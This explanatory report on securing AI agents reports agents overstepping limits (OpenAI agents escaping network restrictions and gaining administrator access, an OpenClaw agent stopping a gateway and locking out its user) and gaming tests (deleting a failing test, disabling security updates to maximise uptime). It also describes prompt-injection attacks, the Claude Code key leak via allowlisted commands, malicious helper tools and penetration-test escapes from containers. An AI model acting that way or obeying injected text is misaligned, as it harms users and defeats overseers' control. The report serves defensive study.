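# The security burden on developers of AI agents, and what secure-by-design practice could look like

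## What an agent is and which parts of a computer system it touches

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model repeatedly chooses and calls tools to carry out a task. A tool is any interface through which the program reads or changes something outside the model, such as a file reader, a command line, a browser or an email account. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which takes in and produces text. Tools let an agent do things that a text-only chatbot cannot, such as delete a folder. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) uses a definition from the software developer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

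Programs have always acted on people's behalf, but a programmer usually specified in advance what they could do. An agent works out its sequence of actions while it runs, based on a request in ordinary language and whatever it reads along the way. Those actions reach files, networks and other companies' services, and the agent's developer has to secure all of them together. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, who test such products at IBM Research, describe this as a significant burden on developers.

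### One request through the loop

Someone who maintains a software project might ask an AI agent to "fix this reported bug" and point it to a report on GitHub, the website where many projects keep their code and track bugs. Eykholt and colleagues describe a proprietary assistant for this job. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works internally. Together, the two accounts cover every step of the task.

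The agent first assembles a prompt, the full text that the model will read. The maintainer's sentence is a small part of it. Codex adds general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders it may write to, and the name of the current folder. Each message in the prompt has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. From most weight to least, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. A bug-fixing agent also needs the bug report. The assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested passed along the whole report, every comment under it, and a copy of the project's code.

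The program sends the prompt to the model, and the model returns either a final answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as reading a file. The program parses the request and runs the tool, so the model never opens the file itself. The program then appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The second request might be to search for the function named in the error message, the third to change a line, and the tenth to run the project's tests. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer.

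Pirch and colleagues express this in a few lines of pseudocode. A message list M starts with the system prompt and the user's prompt. Each round computes x = LLM(M) and appends x to M. If x is a tool call, the program runs the tool and appends the result to M too. The loop stops when the task is complete or after a set maximum number of rounds. The maintainer's request, a stranger's bug report and the output of every tool therefore all go into the same list, which the model reads as one stream.

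The list cannot grow indefinitely because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) it can handle in one call, including both input and output. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls. When the conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute, so an instruction from early in the task may remain only in condensed form.

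An agent's final message is often its least important output. Codex leaves changed files on the user's machine. The GitHub assistant posts a comment or a pull request, a proposed change that someone with permission to change the code can accept or reject.

### The layers underneath

A single tool call passes through several layers of the computer system, each with its own objects and its own checks. Suppose the model issues a call to run the project's tests, which need a missing library. The agent program receives the call and sends a line of text to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell starts a process, and the operating system controls which files that process may open. The process then requests a network connection to download the library, and a remote package service accepts or refuses the download request.

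| Layer | What it handles | What it typically checks |
|---|---|---|
| Application (the agent program) | Tool calls and their arguments | Whether the tool exists, whether the arguments have the right form, whether the settings call for the user's approval |
| Shell | Lines of command text | Whether the line is well formed; a list of permitted commands is something the agent's developer has to add |
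| Operating system | Processes, files, accounts | Whether the account behind the process may read, write or run this file |
| Network | Addresses and connections | Whether a rule allows traffic to this destination |
| Outside service | Its own accounts and records | Whether the credential carries the right to perform this operation |

Security engineers have long relied on such layering. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, list the traditional layers as hardware, operating-system kernel, process and network, and point out that each interface suits a different kind of rule. The kernel is the core of the operating system, through which programs reach files and devices. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, uses the web browser as its example. The kernel can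 stop a browser from writing to a particular directory, but the browser has to control which cookies go to which website, because the kernel cannot identify cookies. GitHub's checks concern roles in a project. In the cases that Eykholt and colleagues considered, a contributor could at most view the code and open bug reports, while an owner could change the code.

### Who builds it, who runs it

Four parties share the work. The agent developer builds the agent's tools, permissions, prompts and running environment. The model developer trains the underlying model. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent on its own data and systems, and the user is the person who gives it a task.

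In practice the roles overlap. OpenAI is both model developer and agent developer for Codex. The team behind the GitHub assistant hosted open-source models on its own machines but had probably not trained them. Someone who installs OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs in the user's own environment, is both deployer and user. They can extend it with "skills", which are packages of instructions, sometimes with programs attached, that strangers publish in online marketplaces. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, addresses organisations that design, develop, deploy and operate agents as a single audience.

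Distinguishing the four still helps because each controls different layers. An agent developer picks the tools but usually has little control over what the model has learned. A deployer sets up the accounts and the firewall. This division easily leaves gaps. For example, Codex puts a sandbox (an enforced boundary on files and network access) around only its own shell tool. Bolin notes that tools a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

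### Three ways to a harmful action

Suppose the bug report ends with a paragraph asking any AI system that reads it to post the project's stored passwords in a public comment. The maintainer did not write that paragraph and may never have read it. If the model follows it, the attacker has carried out an indirect prompt injection, because the text reached the model through material it read for its task. In a direct injection, the attacker addresses the agent directly, such as by typing the same demand into the chat box of a company's support agent.

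An indirect attack needs very little access. In Eykholt and colleagues' threat model for the GitHub assistant, the attacker only needs to be able to open a bug report. A project owner, acting in good faith, then applies the tag that starts the agent working on the report.

Much of an agent's usefulness depends on following some of the instructions it finds in what it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to summarise a bug report, discovers that the report depends on another one, and decides to summarise both. Agents also change what they do after reading tool documentation. In their account, such cases differ from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it shifts the task. Both are hard for a program to determine.

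An agent can also do harm without an attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* distinguishes external manipulation, model errors and misaligned objectives. For example, a model error could occur if the maintainer asks the agent to clear out old test data and the model misidentifies the database. The agent would then delete customer records, which nobody wanted and which doesn't help with the task.

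An agent with a misaligned objective serves its task, or at least the measure of success it is working towards, by means that nobody authorised. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they require restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming. A far more serious case occurred during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI. Agents pursuing their assigned tasks, with no outsider directing them, got round their network restrictions, broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

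An outside observer can find it hard to tell an agent's error from an unauthorised shortcut. An agent that deletes a failing test may have wrongly judged the test obsolete, or may have chosen deletion as the quickest way to make all the remaining tests pass, and the record of its actions could look identical in both cases. A check on the action itself doesn't need to establish why the agent acted, which is one reason security engineers tend to define their goal as preventing certain actions whatever the cause.

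### How a phone checks an app

The terms for such checks are older than agents, and phone apps illustrate them. On Android phones, apps can reach the camera, location data, text messages, network connections and some other resources only through the operating system, according to Android's *App security* documentation. An app has to declare which of these it needs in a file called the manifest. If a torch app tries to read the phone's location without having declared it, the system normally refuses the request and returns an error. If the app did declare it, Android also shows the user a prompt to allow or deny access, as it does for other sensitive resources. For a few things, such as direct control of the SIM card, ordinary apps have no interface to call.

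The security policy defines which actions and information flows the system allows. On the phone, it consists of the system's own rules, the app's declared permissions and the user's answers. The reference monitor compares each request with the policy before the system acts on it. Complete mediation is the requirement that the reference monitor check every security-relevant request. Android therefore places its permission checks at the lowest level it can. A check inside the app's own code would be useless because the app's author could leave it out.

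The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Here it includes the operating system, the reference monitor and the stored policy. The torch app is outside it, because the location data should be safe even if the app is buggy or hostile. A part belongs to the trusted computing base if the protection relies on it, even if nobody planned it that way. If only the model's training keeps an agent from mailing out a password file, the model is in the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that many AI systems are in this position.

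The reference monitor goes back at least to Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account. The panel represented the access policy as a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in each cell. The reference monitor, which enforces the matrix, had to be impossible to tamper with, run on every access, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. The panel found that GCOS III, an existing operating system, failed the second condition because most of it ran in a mode that suspended the memory checks, and the third because it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. The US government's catalogue of security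 controls still specifies the same three properties (CSF Tools, *AC-25*).

### The classical design principles

Three years after Anderson's report, Saltzer and Schroeder published the field's best-known list of design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Smith's *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces the list to a 1974 article in which Saltzer drew five principles from work on Multics, an early system that many people used at once. The 1975 paper had eight principles, most of which later entered the US Defense Department's standard for computer security.

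- Economy of mechanism: keep the protective part small and simple, because flaws in it do not show up in normal use.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule grants it.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object.
- Open design: depend on secret keys, never on a secret design.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys instead of one.
- Least privilege: give each program and user only the permissions that the job needs.
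- Least common mechanism: share as little machinery as possible between users, since anything they share can carry information from one to another.
- Psychological acceptability: make protection easy enough that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. They had no proof that following the principles would make a system secure, and they treated them as warnings that a design which breaks one deserves a second look. They thought two ideas from physical security, estimating how much work an attack would take and keeping a reliable record of break-ins, applied only imperfectly to computer systems. Despite their doubts about the second, event logs are now standard.

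Saltzer and Schroeder considered complete mediation the main support of their whole scheme. Smith later called it sensible but obsolete, using email as the example. A packet filter admits or drops individual packets but cannot recognise a virus in a message. Other servers scan the message for viruses and spam, and the recipient may then check a digital signature, so no single component makes the whole decision. The decision about an agent's tool call is similarly divided among the shell, the operating system, the network and the outside service, each of which checks only the part visible to it.

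## Why an agent's behaviour cannot be judged one layer at a time

A security decision can be divided among layers when each layer can judge its part separately, but an agent's actions often can't be judged that way. Suppose an agent saves a customer list to a folder, and another program publishes everything in that folder on the company's website. The operating system checks only whether the agent's account has permission to write to the folder. It does, so the operating system allows the save, and the other program then publishes the list.

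Cross-layer behaviour is a sequence of agent actions whose effect depends on what happens at more than one layer. It can occur without an attacker, misused authority or a second agent.

A multi-step attack requires an attacker, but it can stay within one layer. For example, someone might guess a password, log in to a web service and change the account's recovery address. All three steps happen inside that service, and its records cover them.

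A confused deputy is a privileged program induced to use its authority, even for a single action, on behalf of someone who lacks it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can get the agent to approve payments, which look legitimate in the audit logs because the agent had permission to approve them.

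Emergent behaviour among agents comes only from their interaction, such as when two agents keep handing the same task back to each other. A single agent, however, can easily act across layers.

### The layers that agents lack

Christodorescu and colleagues write that agentic systems "lack these layers", meaning the traditional ones from hardware to network. This describes the path from the user's request to the tool call, which has almost no layers. Below the tool call, all the usual layers are in place, and the call can pass through a shell, an operating system and a network.

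An ordinary app goes through several stages before it acts. The developer of a torch app, for example, writes a fixed program and declares its permissions, and a reviewer can read the code to find out why it asks for each one. An agent goes from a sentence to a tool call in one step. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed program to analyse, because it in effect writes many programs as it goes.

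This leaves a semantic gap, meaning that people think of a rule in different terms from those a layer can enforce. The gap is especially wide for browser agents that work by clicking and typing. A user may want the agent never to delete a message, but the agent's tools specify clicks by screen position, and a rule about positions fails when the page layout changes.

Christodorescu and colleagues discuss ceLLMate, a sandbox that applies its rules to the requests the browser sends to the website. Whatever the agent clicks on, deleting a message produces a deletion request, and a rule can refer to that request. The website's developers have to supply information about what the requests mean. Deriving such rules automatically from what a user asks the agent to do is still a research problem.

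### Two permitted actions and a leaked key

The argument against judging an agent layer by layer has four premises:

1. Each layer's checks use that layer's own vocabulary, such as command names, file permissions or network addresses.
2. The agent composes its actions while it runs, so nobody has reviewed the sequence beforehand.
3. No single layer has access to both the user's intent and the eventual effect.
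4. Steps that every layer allows can add up to a result that the security policy forbids.

If these hold, a developer can't conclude that an agent behaved acceptably just because every layer approved its part.

A 2025 flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a good test case. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, a post by the security researcher who found the flaw, describes the agent's permission checks. The file-reading tool could read files in the current project without the user's permission. Shell commands needed the user's approval, except for those on a built-in list that the developers had treated as safe. The list included several network diagnostics, which test things like whether another machine is reachable.

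A diagnostic tests a connection, but it also sends a request to outside servers, and the agent chooses some of the text in that request. The list made sense only if a diagnostic did nothing beyond the test. The researcher hid instructions in a source file that Claude Code was analysing. Claude Code then read a secret key from another file in the project and sent it out through a diagnostic, without asking the user about either action.

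| Layer | What its check covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Application (Claude Code) | A file read inside the project; a command on the pre-approved list | Ran both without asking |
| Shell | Well-formed command text | Ran it |
| Operating system | A process in the user's own account opening the user's own file | Allowed it |
| Network | A routine request of a kind that most programs make | Let it through |

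A rule against sending secrets to unknown recipients would have forbidden this, but none of the four checks considered whether the data was secret or who would receive it. GitHub Advisory Database's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and rates its severity at 7.1 out of 10. Anthropic received the report on 26 May 2025 and had fixed the flaw by 6 June. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), the flaw's public record, includes an August entry from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none".

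*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies the leak as a failure of least privilege and of secure information flow, but not of complete mediation, because Claude Code did check the command against its list, even though the list was wrong. The paper classifies eleven published attacks on agents. All involved a forbidden flow of information, but only three involved a failure of complete mediation. The researchers chose the cases themselves, so the proportions may not hold for attacks in general, but they suggest that checking every request is not enough.

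### How well the premises hold up

The premise about vocabulary is true of layers as they usually come, but developers can extend a layer's vocabulary, as ceLLMate does for web requests, or write better rules in the existing one. To repair Claude Code, the researcher proposed removing the diagnostics from the list so that the user would have to approve them. This changes only one layer, but working out that it was necessary took knowledge of another, because a command's name doesn't reveal what it sends over the network. Developers can therefore often enforce a rule at a single layer, but they have to understand several layers to choose the rule.

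How much an agent composes at run time depends on its tools. An agent with three read-only tools and no network access can do little by combining them, while one with a shell can run thousands of programs in any order and with any arguments.

The idea that no layer has access to both intent and effect has a formal counterpart in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026). If a defence reads only one layer's data, and an attack's payload lies entirely in another layer's data, with no overlap between the two, the defence gets the same input with or without the attack and so cannot detect it.

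This result is true, but it follows almost immediately from the assumptions. Its practical importance depends on how often real defences and attacks fit them. Chu argues that most deployed defences read only one kind of data. Chu's layers are parts of the agent, such as the model, its memory and its tools, so the result doesn't directly concern operating systems or networks.

Claude Code fits the assumptions only partly. The user's request, the file read and the outgoing command all passed through the agent program, which could in principle have compared them, but its check used only the command's name. The premise therefore partly describes how developers tend to build checks. It is hardest to avoid when the effect happens on someone else's server.

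The Claude Code leak shows that permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. This can also happen without an attacker. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user told the agent OpenClaw about a suspicious web crawler and asked it to "completely eliminate" the risk, with no need for confirmation. The agent inspected the network connections, flagged two addresses and noticed that its own gateway, the service behind the user's web interface, had authentication switched off.

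The agent tried to block the addresses, but the firewall tool wasn't installed. It then tried to correct the gateway's settings, but the file was outside its permitted workspace. Finally, it stopped the gateway's process and tried to restart it by hand. The gateway did not recover, and the user lost access.

Deng and colleagues consider this a case of an agent exceeding its authority, though the user's wording arguably authorised much of what it did. The user surely didn't want an outage, but a check on individual steps would have had trouble preventing one. Administrators restart services all the time, and a rule against restarts would have blocked many useful repairs.

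### Millions of sequences and a single rule

Developers cannot find every harmful combination of actions by testing, because there are too many combinations to try. An agent with 20 tools can call them in 20⁵ = 3.2 million different sequences of five, and adding one more tool creates almost 900,000 more. The arguments to each call can also vary, and many tasks take far more than five calls.

A monitor can, however, enforce a rule without a list of sequences. Suppose that once an agent has read a secret, it may send data only to approved addresses. The monitor can enforce this by storing only whether the agent has read a secret yet. Before any action that sends data, it checks this record and compares the destination with the approved list. The same check covers all 3.2 million sequences, and longer ones too. A rule like this, which must hold at every point in every run, is called an invariant.

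*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes enforcing such rules at the agent's action boundary, meaning all the interfaces through which the agent can reach or affect protected resources. The monitor can be split across several components, such as a gateway for tool calls and a proxy for network traffic, as long as together they achieve complete mediation.

The number of sequences is therefore a strong argument against exhaustive testing but a weak one against enforcement. Classification is a harder problem for monitors, because someone has to specify which files hold secrets and which actions send data. Claude Code's list contained an error of this kind, and even a flawless monitor using that list would have allowed the same key to leak.

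A strict rule can also block legitimate work. Once an agent has read the key, the rule above would stop it from downloading a library from a new source, even if the task required it. And *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy doesn't establish that the policy matches what the user meant.

### Secure components, insecure system

Computer scientists were studying combinations of secure components long before AI agents existed. One standard for such components is noninterference, which requires that nothing an ordinary user observes depends on what a user with access to secrets does. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, examines whether a system built from components that meet this standard also meets it. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, works through McCullough's example of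 how the combined system can fail to do so.

Two components might each process secret jobs and accept cancel commands from ordinary users. A component with no job in progress may report that there was nothing to cancel, or it may send no report. An ordinary user who gets no report therefore cannot tell whether the component has received secret jobs. A user who does get a report cannot tell either, because the component may have received secret jobs earlier and finished them.

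The two components can be connected in a loop, so that each one's finished jobs become new jobs for the other. If jobs pass between them instantly, a secret job circulates indefinitely once somebody submits it, and one of the components is always busy with it. Both can report that there was nothing to cancel only if nobody has submitted a secret job, so an ordinary user who receives both reports learns that nobody has.

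In McLean's example, if an idle component sends its report half the time, both reports arrive 25% of the time when there are no secret jobs and never when there is one. McLean shows that if the components work fast enough, neither leaks anything on its own, but together they leak about 0.17 bits per symbol (the probabilities McLean lists give 0.16). One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A malicious program with access to secrets could use this leak to signal them slowly to an outsider.

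The problem, according to McLean, is feedback. Running components side by side or in a one-way chain generally preserves the security properties in the paper, but connecting them in a loop often does not. Some properties do survive, such as restrictiveness, which McCullough (1990) describes in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*. A system has this property whenever all its components have it. Zakinthinos and Lee proved that noninterference survives composition without feedback, and found a way to connect components that preserves it with feedback.

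Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* shows that running two systems in parallel can violate the condition enforced by several practical information-flow tools, even when each system satisfies it alone.

An agent is a feedback loop too, since each tool's output goes back to the model and influences the next call. The theorems don't apply directly to agents, because they concern components with exactly specified behaviour, and a language model that mixes all its input together doesn't satisfy noninterference. But they do show that secure parts don't always make a secure whole. An agent developer who relies on separate approvals for each component therefore needs some further reason to think that the approved property still holds once the components are connected.

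McLean's analysis also implies a limit on what a monitor can do. Noninterference is a property of the whole set of runs a system could produce. Roughly, whatever an ordinary user observes in one run must also be possible in runs with different secret activity. A monitor that watches a single run can't determine whether those other runs are possible. It can enforce a cruder rule about that run, such as the one about secrets and approved addresses.

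Ordinary faults can also spread from one component to later steps and eventually the whole system, which is called a cascading failure. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical case in which a small coordination flaw makes several agents replan and hand off tasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false output, and others accept it as true. One agent selects a malicious or misconfigured tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system and exposes sensitive data. Fixing the coordination flaw would prevent this chain, but the agents would still accept each other's output without checking it.

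### Tools that attach themselves to other tools

In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured a failure that arises when real agent tools are used together. Agent developers often import tools in bundles, and the model decides which to call by reading their descriptions. An attacker can describe a malicious tool as a helper for a popular one, for example as a way to check the popular tool's input. The model then tends to call the malicious tool just before or after the popular one.

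The two development frameworks in the study, LangChain and LlamaIndex, don't let tools read each other's results directly. But the model passes information between tools, so a tool can request that information from the model. Li and colleagues call this harvesting when the tool collects data and polluting when it alters data. In one of their runs, a request for Netflix's share price became a request for Nike's.

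The researchers collected 281 tools from the frameworks' public repositories and could set up and run 66 of them. For each of these, their test program, Chord, generated malicious helpers and ran agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o on suitable tasks. It tried helpers before and after the target tool, for five rounds each. A tool counted as vulnerable if at least one attack succeeded.

| Result | LangChain (37 tools) | LlamaIndex (29 tools) | Total (66 tools) |
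|---|---|---|---|
| Helper inserted itself into the task | 27 | 23 | 50 |
| Helper harvested data | 27 | 21 | 48 |
| Helper polluted data | 22 | 23 | 45 |

These figures measure how easily a malicious helper could exploit ordinary tools, not how many malicious helpers are in circulation, since the researchers made their own. One success in several attempts is also a low threshold, but many tools far exceeded it. Among the tools where insertion worked, the median success rate was 100% when the helper ran before the target.

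Li and colleagues then added four existing defences, one at a time, and repeated the attacks on 10 of the tools. Helpers inserted themselves before the target in 78% of attempts without a defence and in 60% to 77% with one. Harvesting in that position did not become less common. The sample is small, but none of the four defences looked dependable.

More capable models were easier to exploit. Insertion before the target succeeded 26% of the time with Llama-4-Scout, 58% with GPT-OSS-120B and 75% with GPT-4o. The weakest model often failed to make valid tool calls or to work out how the tools were related. All three are well behind today's best models, so success rates may be quite different with current agents.

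Most of the attack takes place inside the application layer, so the study is better evidence about combining components than about crossing layers. The attack does cross layers when a helper sends the data it has collected to its own server. A firewall would probably not block this, because legitimate tools contact their servers all the time.

### What shells and browsers already did

A security engineer might object that none of this is new. Shell users have always combined harmless commands into powerful sequences, browsers run code from strangers, and many programs accept plug-ins. CPS-VO's *Secure Composition of Systems and Policies*, a research project summary, notes that attackers have exploited interactions between individually secure components in browsers, network protocols and system software. Embrace The Red calls the Claude Code leak "classic" data exfiltration.

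The objection is right about the channels and the composition problem, but agents differ in how the sequence of actions is chosen. Somebody writes a shell script before it runs, and others can review it, whereas an agent's model picks each action during the task, partly based on text from strangers.

Christodorescu and colleagues consider dynamic code loading, where a program brings in new code while running, the closest precedent. Web pages do this constantly, and browser developers built several protections for it. A page can restrict which outside scripts it loads, confine outside content to a separate frame, and verify that a script hasn't changed since the page's developer approved it. Browsers also limit which data a script from another site can read.

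Agents lack good equivalents of the safeguards for web scripts. A script usually comes from an explicit address over an encrypted connection, but the origin of an instruction in an agent's context is hard to establish. A browser can enforce the limits on a frame, whereas training a model to give some instructions less weight than others only makes it likely to do so. Website owners also choose which scripts to include, while users often leave agents to find some of their instructions themselves.

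Screening the material for malicious text may not be enough either. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* describes a later demonstration in which the repository contained no malicious instructions or code. Claude Code followed ordinary installation steps and, in doing so, gave the attacker control of the machine.

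## What developers have to secure, and what penetration tests found

An agent developer has to guard against harmful combinations of actions without knowing which ones will occur. Eykholt and colleagues call this work a security burden but do not break it down. It can be divided into four kinds of work: knowing the threats, choosing the boundaries, keeping those boundaries correct as tools and models change, and answering for failures.

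Developers have to read a lot to know the threats. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 papers on agent security, of which 51 present attacks and 60 present defences. It lists six routes of attack, including instructions planted on a web page and a backdoor trained into the model. Which routes matter depends on the agent's design. An agent that keeps memories between sessions and installs tools from strangers gives an attacker many more places to plant malicious content than a plain chatbot does.

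Developers have to decide what the agent may read, change and contact, and which layer should enforce each limit. They have to secure the software around the model as well as the model itself. *Agent Audit* (Zhang and Nian, 2026) traces many failures to that software, such as tool code that passes untrusted text to a dangerous operation, or deployment files that expose a credential.

Boundaries also go out of date. The next version of a calendar tool may be able to send email, and a new model may use an old tool in ways the previous model didn't. Developers have to notice these changes and revise the permissions.

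Answering for failures means noticing that an agent has done something wrong, stopping it, finding out what it read and did, repairing the damage and telling the people affected. Much of this depends on choices the developer made long before the failure, especially about what the agent logs.

The burden differs from risk, which is how likely harm is and how bad it would be. A developer who ignores security does very little work but leaves a high risk. The burden also differs from legal liability, which is about who has to pay compensation or face penalties and depends on contracts and statutes. A volunteer who maintains an open-source agent may have no legal duty to its users but still be the only person able to fix it.

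### The bug-fixing assistant

In 2025 Eykholt and colleagues at IBM ran penetration tests (authorized attacks meant to find a system's flaws) on two proprietary agents, which they do not name. Most earlier research had looked at open-source agents. Proprietary agents might have been safer, because companies often have stricter coding standards and formal security reviews.

One of them was the GitHub assistant for fixing bugs, which works in two stages. First, one or more agents each propose where the fault lies and how to fix it. A majority vote or a judging model picks a proposal, and the program posts it as a comment. If the owner has switched on editing, further agents then write the code change, and a judging model picks the best version.

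The testers considered attacks by a contributor, who could do little more than open bug reports, and by a project owner who wanted to reach other people's projects or the machines that ran the assistant. The testers had the assistant's source code and a diagram of its infrastructure, but they believe a determined outsider could have worked out much the same information from the assistant's responses. They attacked a copy in an isolated environment, so no customer was at risk.

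The assistant had two main protections. First, an owner had to tag the report at the start and could reject the proposed change at the end. Second, the assistant could run only shell commands from a fixed list. The developers drew up the list from commands that the agent often used in benchmark tests, leaving out the ones they considered dangerous. They also banned certain options of the permitted commands and blocked the shell feature that redirects a command's output.

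A contributor could get past the people by exploiting how the assistant checked bug reports. The assistant compared the error messages in a report with the code, without trying to reproduce the bug, and when the two disagreed, it often treated the report as correct. An attacker could therefore invent an error and tell the assistant to alter its working copy of the code to match. The assistant then based its proposed fix on the altered copy, although the original project hadn't changed.

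The owner had little chance of spotting this in the report, because GitHub's formatting language allows text that is invisible on the displayed page, which the owner read, but present in the raw text, which the assistant read. Failed attacks also helped attackers, because the assistant's comments gave detailed feedback. Anyone could refine an attack on their own project before trying it on a more valuable one.

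The command list also failed because several of the permitted commands have little-known features that start other programs, so permission to run one of them allowed almost any program to run. The testers used this to open a connection from the assistant's container to a machine outside the company. A container gives a program its own view of files and processes on a shared machine. This one was poorly isolated and could reach internal resources, including cloud storage that held copies of subscribers' projects. A bug report on one project could therefore expose the private code of others.

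### The agent-building platform

The other product was a feature of an AI service that let users build chatbot agents. A user picked tools from a library, tried out the agent in a chat window and published it at a randomly generated public address. The testers assumed the attacker was a user with a legitimate account. Such a user could obviously build a malicious agent, so the testers looked instead for ways to get from an agent into the platform that ran it.

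They got in through two tools. One was an interpreter that ran Python code written by the model. The other let users define new tools in Python, and the platform ran that code on its servers with few restrictions. The platform's developers regarded the feature as a playground and assumed that users would add safeguards before putting an agent into production.

When the testers asked the model for code that would give them remote control of the machine, it identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The tool builder had a debugging feature that bypassed the model and ran a custom tool with any arguments the user chose. Even a model that refused every dangerous request could not have prevented misuse of that feature.

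The container around this code was poorly isolated. It could connect to any outside address and access sensitive resources on the host machine, and it put few limits on the requests programs could make to the kernel. The testers also found security certificates and the addresses of internal services inside it, which could help an attacker get further into the company's systems.

Some files also persisted from one container to the next, so one user might have been able to read data left by another user's session. Eykholt and colleagues describe this as a risk and do not report finding another customer's data.

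### What the teams had relied on

After the tests, Eykholt and colleagues asked the development teams what security measures they had put in place beforehand. The teams described habits that had worked well enough for ordinary software.

The GitHub assistant's team relied on user consent, arguing that an owner who tags a report is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent." The tag therefore authorises whatever the model does after reading the report, even though the owner could not see the whole report. Treating a click as consent is sensible in a conventional program, where someone who presses a button marked "run tests" knows roughly what will happen because a developer decided it in advance.

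The attack reached other subscribers' code and the company's own cloud. Even with better visibility, the owner of one project would have had no authority to consent to that.

The same team relied on its lists of permitted and forbidden commands. Checking a command's name is fairly safe in a conventional program, where a programmer writes the command and leaves a gap only for something like a file name. But an agent's model writes the whole line, and an attacker can influence what it writes. The developers had learned from benchmark tests which commands the agent needed, but not what an attacker could do with them.

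The matching was also crude. A command that matched the permitted list skipped the check against the forbidden list, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one. Other developers have made similar mistakes. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025), a report by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes attacks on three popular agents through pre-approved commands, and points out that security engineers had long known the dangers of filtering commands. Relying on such filtering was therefore the hardest of the three to justify, even before agents existed.

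Finally, the agents ran on cloud infrastructure that had previously hosted other applications and came with logging and monitoring. The monitoring was built on the assumption that attackers are usually outsiders trying to get in, which holds for ordinary applications because they offer a fixed set of functions that the company's own staff wrote. The agents' malicious actions came from a trusted internal service, and the monitoring did not flag them. Eykholt and colleagues compare such an agent to an insider whom an outsider can control.

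The logs recorded what the agent did to its surroundings, but not always its sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results. This would have made it harder to account for a failure. An investigator could have learned that a file had changed without learning which sentence in which bug report had led to the change.

The platform's developers assumed that users would supply the safeguards. This is normal for programming tools that people run on their own computers, where they mostly endanger themselves. But on the platform, the code ran on the provider's machines, so safeguards that a careful user added to their own agent could not have stopped a hostile user from attacking the host.

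### How far two tests can take us

The tests show that two commercial products had these flaws despite internal review, but not how common such flaws are. One team tested both products, and Eykholt and colleagues don't explain why they chose these two from all their engagements. They also give no success rates. A penetration tester needs only one way in, so an attack that works once in fifty attempts still counts as a finding, but a defender would also want to know how often it works.

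Their claim that proprietary and open-source agents have similar weaknesses is therefore about the kinds of flaw, since they had no comparison that could show how often flaws occur in each. The products also date from 2025, and models and agent software have changed a lot since then. When the same team reviewed OpenClaw in February 2026, they found many more built-in defences, though the main session still ran without a sandbox by default.

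In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 security advisories that mentioned LLM-related components, published on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. They found no new class of coding error specific to LLM software. The most common category was code injection, in which a program runs an attacker's input as code, followed by command injection and the unsafe loading of stored data.

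That last result is weaker than it sounds, because advisories use a standard catalogue of weaknesses and a new kind of flaw would probably be filed under the nearest existing category. Shifat and colleagues partly correct for this by relabelling 100 of the advisories with a list of risks written for LLM applications. Supply-chain problems, meaning compromised models, data, tools or dependencies, appeared in 44% of them, excessive permissions or autonomy in 20%, and prompt injection in 18%. More than one risk applied in 37% of them. So the coding errors are of familiar types, but attackers often reach them through the model, and the standard record has no field for that.

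Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity) on GitHub. In 148 of them, the agent could cause commands to run on the host machine. Of these, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation, but only 103 had a sandbox or other isolation. The GitHub assistant's developers had similarly relied more on consent than on isolation.

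The agent could potentially reach credentials in 155 projects, and 36% of those projects had no visible mechanism for managing secrets or removing them from logs and output.

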